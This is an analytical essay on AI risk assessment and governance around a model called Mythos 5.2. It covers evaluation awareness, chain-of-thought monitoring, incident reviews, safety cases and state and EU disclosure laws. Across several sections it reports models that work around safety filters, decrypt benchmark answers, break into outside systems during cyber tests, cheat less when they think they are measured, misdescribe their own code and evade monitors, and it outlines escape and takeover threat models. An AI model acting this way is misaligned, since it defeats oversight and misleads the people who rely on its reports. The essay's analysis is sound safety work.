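The headings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by Mowshowitz (2026), indicate that other tests covered honesty, impossible tasks and the publication of harmful content in public software libraries. Anthropic also ran an automated audit. An investigator used interpretability tools to go through the audit transcripts, and an AI judge scored how strongly the model's internal activity showed certain states, such as awareness of a test. Similar tools missed many of the planted aims in the auditing games, so finding nothing with them is limited reassurance.

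Monitoring early use inside the company is valuable because the tasks are real. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the previous version, reports that in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started other agents with the checks switched off. Each time, these actions seemed aimed at finishing the user's task. The monitors found no deliberate underperformance or long-term deception, though they could report only what they were able to recognise.

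Two outside organisations tested Mythos 5.2 before its release: the UK AI Security Institute and METR, which measures what AI models can do. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR received no payment, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary.

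METR's work is evidence of what the model can do, not of what it aims to do. In its summary of a similar test of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) said that it had not tried to assess alignment. Both organisations also worked with pre-release versions, and METR's observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. Further training in between could have changed the model's behaviour.

### The argument for a "low" rating

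Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called "Model 2", argues from eight claims. The system cards of later models update the report, so the argument for Mythos 5.2 is largely about earlier models, plus an account of what has changed.

The danger is that a model with wide access inside an organisation uses that access to make a later catastrophe more likely. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, lists the eight routes that Anthropic considered, including sabotaging safety research, planting backdoors for future models, copying the model's own weights to outside computers and undermining decisions in major governments.

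Anthropic divides misalignment that arises by accident into three kinds:

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view of the danger | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | It occurs, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in a wide range of situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | The expected harm is low | Likely |

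The report adds that the eight routes cover the main dangers, and that nobody is likely to have made the model misaligned on purpose. Its most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to oversee them. Without this claim, Anthropic could conclude little from having seen no severe misalignment, because a misaligned model that could hide its aims would look the same as an aligned one.

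The same assumption supports Anthropic's confidence in its safeguards. For harm it could still reverse, the company argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them in monitored settings, and that monitors would catch at least one, after which staff would stop the rest. If monitors had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching each attempt, they would miss ten in a row only about one time in 1,000, but a model that had found one method they can't detect might get past them every time.

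According to the commentary, parts of this argument are weak. It says the only support for the claim that every important route was covered is that Anthropic tried hard to think of others. A post from the AI safety group Redwood Research examines a related claim from April that Anthropic's assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment in an earlier model, Mythos Preview. According to the post, current assessments aren't critical, because models at that level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. That is reassuring about Mythos Preview, but it becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

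Anthropic acknowledges several ways its conclusion could be wrong. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and some misalignment might appear only in situations that are hard to find. Models might also recognise tests more often than the company thinks. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is low, though he describes Anthropic's decisions about risk thresholds as "a function of vibes". That description is unkind but partly fair, because there is no formula for deriving a risk rating from sandbox results and monitoring records.

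### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to Pogorelec, the model also voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

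Suspicion does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless. If it doesn't, test results don't reliably predict its behaviour in ordinary use, and running more of the same tests won't help. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of tasks that it takes to be real, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of the testers' conversations, it will misbehave in only 0.04 per cent of them. The testers would then have a 67 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 conversations. If they saw none, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below 0.3 per cent, although the rate in real use could be 1 per cent.

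It is hard to tell how far awareness of being tested affected the results for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of the system card, cites the inspection of the model's internals, in which the AI judge found that the model was treating the situation as a test in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts and that this had shaped a concrete choice. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

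This measure is stricter than the UK institute's because it requires more than considering the possibility. But cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse the affected choices were than they would otherwise have been. That is a serious omission, because the size and direction of the effect determine how far readers should adjust the other results.

Within days of the release, an outside experiment found that Fable 5.2 broke a rule far less often when the prompt said its behaviour was being measured. The experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), used a programming environment designed to elicit a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents'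 behaviour. The same sentence had hardly any effect on Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

The author calls the result tentative. It comes from one environment, chosen because models cheat in it, and few real tests are so clearly identifiable as tests. The sentence might also have acted as a hint to behave well. Even so, a fivefold change from one sentence is a good reason not to assume that a low rate of cheating in a recognisable test predicts how a model will behave elsewhere.

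Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model worked out which web research test it was taking, then decrypted the answers. Its score overstated its research ability, but the test gave some evidence about its willingness to cheat.

A model that is wrongly told it is in a simulation can do real damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate test by the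 UK institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. The models in both sets of tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases.

Greater awareness of being tested is probably not the whole explanation for the improvement in the weakened sandbox, because Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 with a lower awareness score. But that score was still 36 per cent, which is not low. Anthropic could find out more by repeating the scenarios with and without clues that they are tests, or by weakening the internal activity that accompanies awareness. More realistic tests would also help, such as the real conversations that OpenAI replayed to forecast misbehaviour, but they are harder to build for agents that need working tools and accounts.

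### Reading the model's reasoning

Developers can also have a second model monitor the chain of thought, which can reveal why the first model did something when its answer alone may not. Suppose the charity's assistant tells a visitor that the village dentist is very generous. The sentence looks harmless, but the reasoning might show that the assistant chose it to hint at who the largest donor is. Reasoning can also reveal a plan before the model carries it out, and it is one of the places where evaluation awareness appears.

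*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) treats monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a given property of an agent's actions. It distinguishes, among other things, between asking what influenced an answer and asking which steps led to it. A chain of thought could be informative about the steps in a calculation and still leave out the reason for a biased recommendation.

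The hope behind this method is that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. A network performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a long problem it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. It might likewise have to write out a complicated plan to deceive its developers.

That hope is weakening, because the UK institute found in its December report that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a November 2026 study from OpenAI by Wang and colleagues, found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training. If that continues, better models would need to write less, and developers may find it hard to keep reasoning visible by changing only the later stages.

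The UK institute found that models are also getting better at controlling their written reasoning when asked to. Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1 among its most capable models at this and at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which it took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The evidence does seem weak, because a model that can disguise its reasoning on request may never do so otherwise. But the risk report assumes that models mostly lack this kind of covert capability.

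Training can make the reasoning less honest without anyone intending it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) collects several possible causes:

- Developers penalise reasoning that a monitor dislikes, which may teach the model to hide it.
- The program that grades answers accidentally sees the reasoning too.
- The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so rewards for one affect the other.
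- The reward fails to match what the developers want, which is the cause that the paper itself investigates.

Developers can avoid the first two with care, but the third comes with the way they currently build these models.

A monitor can fail even when the model's reasoning is honest and complete. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, ending with the monitor catching the harm. The monitor may miss the harm if it is too weak or colludes with the model it is watching. The paper proposes an indicator for each condition, so that a developer could see roughly which one had failed first.

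Monitoring only a model's actions is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning. When the UK institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

Trusting a model's own account of its work is even riskier. In runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2 described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered. Its explanations sounded so honest that peralice, who was checking the runs, at first thought the grader was faulty.

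Outsiders have to rely on developers for most of this evidence. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared how much of their models' reasoning companies let customers see in May 2026. OpenAI's reasoning models gave only summaries. Anthropic had settings for the full text or a summary, but its Fable and Mythos models showed no reasoning by default. Google displayed the thinking process in its developer console. Companies have commercial reasons to hide reasoning, since competitors could train on it, but hiding it leaves customers unable to check most claims about monitoring.

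### How long the evidence lasts

Anthropic has changed its risk rating as it learned more, including about models it had already released. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk from the company's deployed models at "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic called the risk from Mythos Preview very low but higher than for previous models. When it released Mythos 5 in June, it rated the risk "very low", but in August it raised its overall estimate to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that recent cybersecurity incidents prompted the increase.

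One of those incidents happened in January, but nobody at Anthropic noticed it until August. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search left out the set of transcripts that contained the fourth. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The wider search makes it much less likely that a similar incident remains undiscovered. The delay in noticing the January incident also shows that the lack of reports in the spring of 2026 was weak evidence that no incident had happened.

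The claims that someone might make about Mythos 5.2 therefore differ in both strength and lifespan:

| Claim | Support at release | What would put it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| It used outside credentials or files far less often than Mythos 5 in the weakened sandbox | Strong | Nothing, because it describes past runs |
| It doesn't openly and frequently sabotage ordinary work | Fairly strong, because audits and early use gave many chances to notice | New tools, instructions or kinds of work |
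| It misbehaves as rarely in use as in tests | Weak, because it often suspects a test | Any change in how well it recognises tests |
| It has no severe hidden aim | Moderate if it can't evade oversight, and weak if it can | Better evidence about its covert capabilities, or a new incident |
| It will never cause serious harm | None | |

Even the second claim can stop being true while the parameters stay the same, because new instructions can change a model's behaviour, as they did in Vaid's experiments. A customer who connects Mythos 5.2 to new tools, or puts it in a team of agents, may be using it in conditions the release tests did not cover.

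Each new model needs new evidence, and Anthropic released three models in ten weeks, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled human would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows by roughly half in the ten weeks between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

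Part of the case for the rating is that current models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe undetected. Testers can support that claim only if they can find the limits of what a model can do. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

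## Laws that require disclosure and audits instead of proof

Anthropic decided for itself that the risk from Mythos 5.2 was low enough to release the model. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish how they make such decisions. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union began enforcing its own rules in August 2026. None of the four requires a developer to prove how a model will behave.

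### What developers must show, and to whom

The three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They address catastrophic risk. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control.

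| Regime | What large developers must produce | Who receives it | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new model | The public; the Office of Emergency Services also gets summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | The public and the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
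| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | The public, the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | 72 hours | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | A report that justifies why the model's risks are acceptable | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |

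California's law requires a developer to follow its own framework, in which it chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards. By the time it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, which it can do in a system card. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk is illegal unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer that carefully reaches a wrong conclusion can still comply.

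The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is worded similarly, but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

The incident rules in all three states apply only if someone is hurt, a catastrophic risk materialises, or a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems would probably not qualify. The deadlines start only when the developer discovers an incident or has good reason to suspect one, and Anthropic took seven months to notice one of those break-ins.

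### Auditing a developer's promises

Legislators in California and New York considered requiring independent audits but dropped the requirement. Earlier Californian proposals included third-party audits and a "kill switch" (Steptoe, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*), and New York's original bill also required audits (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Illinois kept audits in its bill, which passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

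Under the Illinois law, the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the auditor gets the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted ones. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

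But the auditor's report must say whether the developer "substantially complied" with the framework (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Suppose a framework promises that staff will run a sandbox test before each release and that a committee will review the result. The auditor can establish that staff ran the test and the committee met. If the model escaped the sandbox in 3 per cent of scenarios, the auditor has no grounds to call this a violation unless the framework set a lower limit.

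Such an audit is still useful, because an auditor could discover that staff skipped a test or left out a bad result. The Illinois law also requires developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says this is meant "to facilitate verification of model claims". Verification here means checking what a company has said about its model, not proving what the model will do.

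### Europe's duty to justify a release

The EU's AI Act goes further by putting extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet these duties. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers can also show compliance in other ways.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a developer that signs it to define measurable levels of risk, leave a safety margin, and release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The developer must then send the AI Office a report that justifies this conclusion in detail and includes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It may have to update the report because of new tools, new kinds of use, a near miss, or developments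 that undermine the tests themselves. Such developments would presumably include evidence that a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

The code comes closest to addressing emergent behaviour in its rules on testing, which require developers to include open-ended tests "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Developers must look for such behaviour, but they can comply without ruling anything out.

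Proof is optional under the code. Its list of possible safeguards includes "techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", alongside filters and staged access. The code doesn't require such guarantees, though its drafters probably knew of the idea, because Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, chaired one of its working groups. The code does require estimates of risk, but these can be ratings such as "moderate" instead of numbers.

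The EU has stronger powers than the states. The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

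The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself.

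### Safety cases

The report that the European code requires is close to a safety case, the kind of structured argument Anthropic made for its models. Safety cases became standard for British offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended that operators be required to argue that their own platform was safe, instead of just following general rules.

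A safety case divides one large claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The charity could make one for its assistant:

- **Main claim:** The assistant will not reveal donor records to visitors to the website.
- **Access:** It can reach the records only through one gateway. The evidence is a review of the code.
- **Blocking:** The gateway refuses every request made during a public conversation. The evidence is a machine-checked proof.
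- **Other sources:** The assistant has no donor details from its instructions or training data. The evidence is a search of the documents, plus tests.
- **Changes:** Staff will redo the case if any of this changes. The evidence is a written procedure.

Only the blocking claim has a proof, and the search for other sources is probably the weakest part. If the charity later lets the assistant read the records to answer questions about receipts, the blocking claim becomes false and the whole argument fails. A good safety case makes such dependencies easy to see.

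A bad safety case can do harm. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave called "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 review. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Haddon-Cave suggested the name "risk case", so that authors would look for dangers instead of reassurance.

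AI developers face the same temptation, because they write the case for a product they want to sell. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several arguments a developer could make, including that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. The argument from incapability is the easiest to support with tests, but it will stop being valid as models improve. The argument from trustworthiness would need evidence about hidden aims that auditors can't yet provide.

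### How regulators approve aircraft and medicines

Aviation regulators don't usually require proof either. A failure that could destroy an airliner must be extremely improbable, which by convention means less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate this for hardware from the failure rates of its parts, but they can't estimate it for software, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave. Regulators therefore examine how the software was developed. For the most critical software, developers must trace every part of the code to a requirement, and their tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

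These methods don't work for a neural network. Nobody can trace a single weight to a requirement, and the same few lines of code run for every input, so testing all the lines reveals little about the network's behaviour.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed what it calls "learning assurance". Under its 2024 guidance on machine learning, a developer defines the conditions in which the network will operate, shows that the training and test data cover them, and provides evidence that performance will carry over to new data from the same conditions. Training must end before approval, and the system must be monitored in service. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later guidance.

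EASA's approach could fit a network like those of ACAS Xu, because engineers can list its five inputs and their ranges. For a general-purpose assistant, the list of operating conditions would have to include nearly anything a person might type. The approach is therefore a good precedent for narrow systems, but it is little evidence that regulators already know how to approve a model such as Mythos 5.2.

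Medicine is closer to AI in one respect, because regulators approve drugs without fully understanding how they work. Scientists still debate how paracetamol relieves pain. Approval depends mainly on trials in which researchers give the drug to some patients and compare them with patients who don't receive it. Trials can miss rare harms for the same statistical reasons that tests of language models can, so doctors keep reporting side effects after approval.

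This worked well for RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus that American regulators licensed in August 1998. Within a year, doctors had reported a cluster of bowel obstructions in vaccinated babies, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. The risk of obstruction was roughly one in 10,000. The manufacturers of the two vaccines that replaced it each ran a trial with more than 60,000 babies.

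American regulators also allow for retraining. The maker of an AI-based medical device can ask them to approve certain future changes in advance, along with the tests each new version must pass. This is practical for a program that looks for tumours in scans, because its task stays the same. It would be much harder for a chatbot whose next version may have abilities nobody listed in advance.

### The argument for partial governance

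Many people conclude that the realistic aim is partial governance, meaning disclosure, audits, monitoring and limits on use. These measures reduce the risk without establishing that a model is safe. Their premises are that proof won't be available soon, that other industries manage on weaker evidence than proof, and that people can notice and correct failures in time.

The claim about proof is mostly right. Nobody can write a full specification for a general-purpose assistant, and researchers can't yet explain a network with 432 parameters. But AI has made it much easier to prove things about ordinary software, which includes a developer's sandbox, access controls and the system that stores its model's weights. Regulators could require proofs for some of these parts now, but none of the four regimes does.

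The comparison with other industries is accurate, but it supports stricter rules than most of those now in force. A regulator must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can fly it, and approve a new drug before a company can sell it. A developer in California can release a model without anyone's permission. Even in Europe, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, though the Commission can intervene if it disagrees.

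Aircraft and drugs also stay the same after approval. A vaccine works the same way in a trial as at a clinic, so a large enough trial is good evidence about later use. Regulators have much less reason to expect a model to behave the same way after approval if it can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

### Noticing failures in time

The most disputed part of the argument is that people can correct failures in time, though recent incidents provide some support for it. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People found out, and the Commission is now asking how the companies have changed their practices. Anthropic raised its risk rating after its own incidents. Partial governance relies on small failures leading to better safeguards.

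高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

Correction can also be too slow, even in aviation, which has experienced regulators, independent investigators and flight recorders. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, investigators soon suspected software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to one faulty sensor. Regulators warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second 737 MAX crashed less than five months later, and the two accidents killed 346 people.

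AI developers have less time, because the length of the tasks that models can complete nearly quadruples in seven months at the rate METR measured. By the time a developer notices a failure like Anthropic's, the developer may be using a far more capable model.

A product that behaves differently during tests can mislead regulators for years. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The fraud began to come to light when researchers from West Virginia put measuring equipment in cars and drove them in normal traffic. Checks on real use can expose behaviour that official tests miss, and AI developers can make similar checks by searching records of how their models are used. But Volkswagen's software used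 a fixed rule to recognise a test, whereas a capable model might also recognise a new kind of check.

Finally, some failures may be impossible to correct. Other industries can learn from accidents because the damage is limited. If a model copied its weights to computers its developer doesn't control, the developer could no longer switch it off. If AI systems took power from people, people could no longer improve the rules. The premise is therefore plausible for leaks, fraud and most cyberattacks, but for the failures that critics worry about most, it relies on the disputed assumption that they could be corrected.

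### Not building, pausing, or adding safeguards

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, accepts that proof is unavailable, but argues in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that nobody has shown advanced AI to be controllable and that developers shouldn't build it until someone does. He relies partly on general limits to verification, but those limits don't rule out proofs about individual systems. His argument about the burden of proof is stronger, because it is reasonable to ask the people taking a risk to justify it when a mistake could be permanent and affect everyone.

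Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar conclusion without impossibility theorems in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training produces aims nobody chose, and that developers can study those aims only in systems too weak to take over. The first system that could take over would have to be safe without having been tested under those conditions. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can't repair after launch.

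This is a serious objection to relying on correction, since it is an extreme case of distribution shift. But to justify being nearly certain of disaster, they must also show that the unchosen aims would almost always be fatal to people and that weaker systems would not give enough warning. Neither has been established. They propose an international halt, with monitoring of anyone who has more than a handful of advanced chips. That would be very difficult politically, but inspectors would only have to verify where chips are and how people use them, which is far easier than verifying what a network will do.

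Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, favours a more limited pause. In an interview published by Patel (2026) as *Paul Christiano*, he said companies should pause further progress on algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, a company that saw its models going wrong couldn't safely slow down, because someone might steal the technology and continue developing it. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow, and the risk of an AI takeover in that year at closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent.

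Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. His position gives him an interest in the company, but the restriction he argued for would probably cost it money. His figures are personal judgements. The proposal has a practical advantage over waiting for proof, because security experts could say roughly when a company had met the condition. It also addresses a weakness of partial governance, since he doubts that current risk assessment and governance are mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly.

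Others think imperfect safeguards are sufficient if there are enough layers of them. As with separately written versions of flight software, this works only if the layers rarely fail together. If a dangerous action can get past all of them for the same reason, for example because the model has information about how the company monitors it, adding another safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help.

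Layers of safeguards are most convincing when they rely on different things, such as a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, a verified gateway that limits its access, and people who can shut it down. They may well be enough for current models. But Anthropic rates its own safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from severe misalignment that is unknown and widespread.
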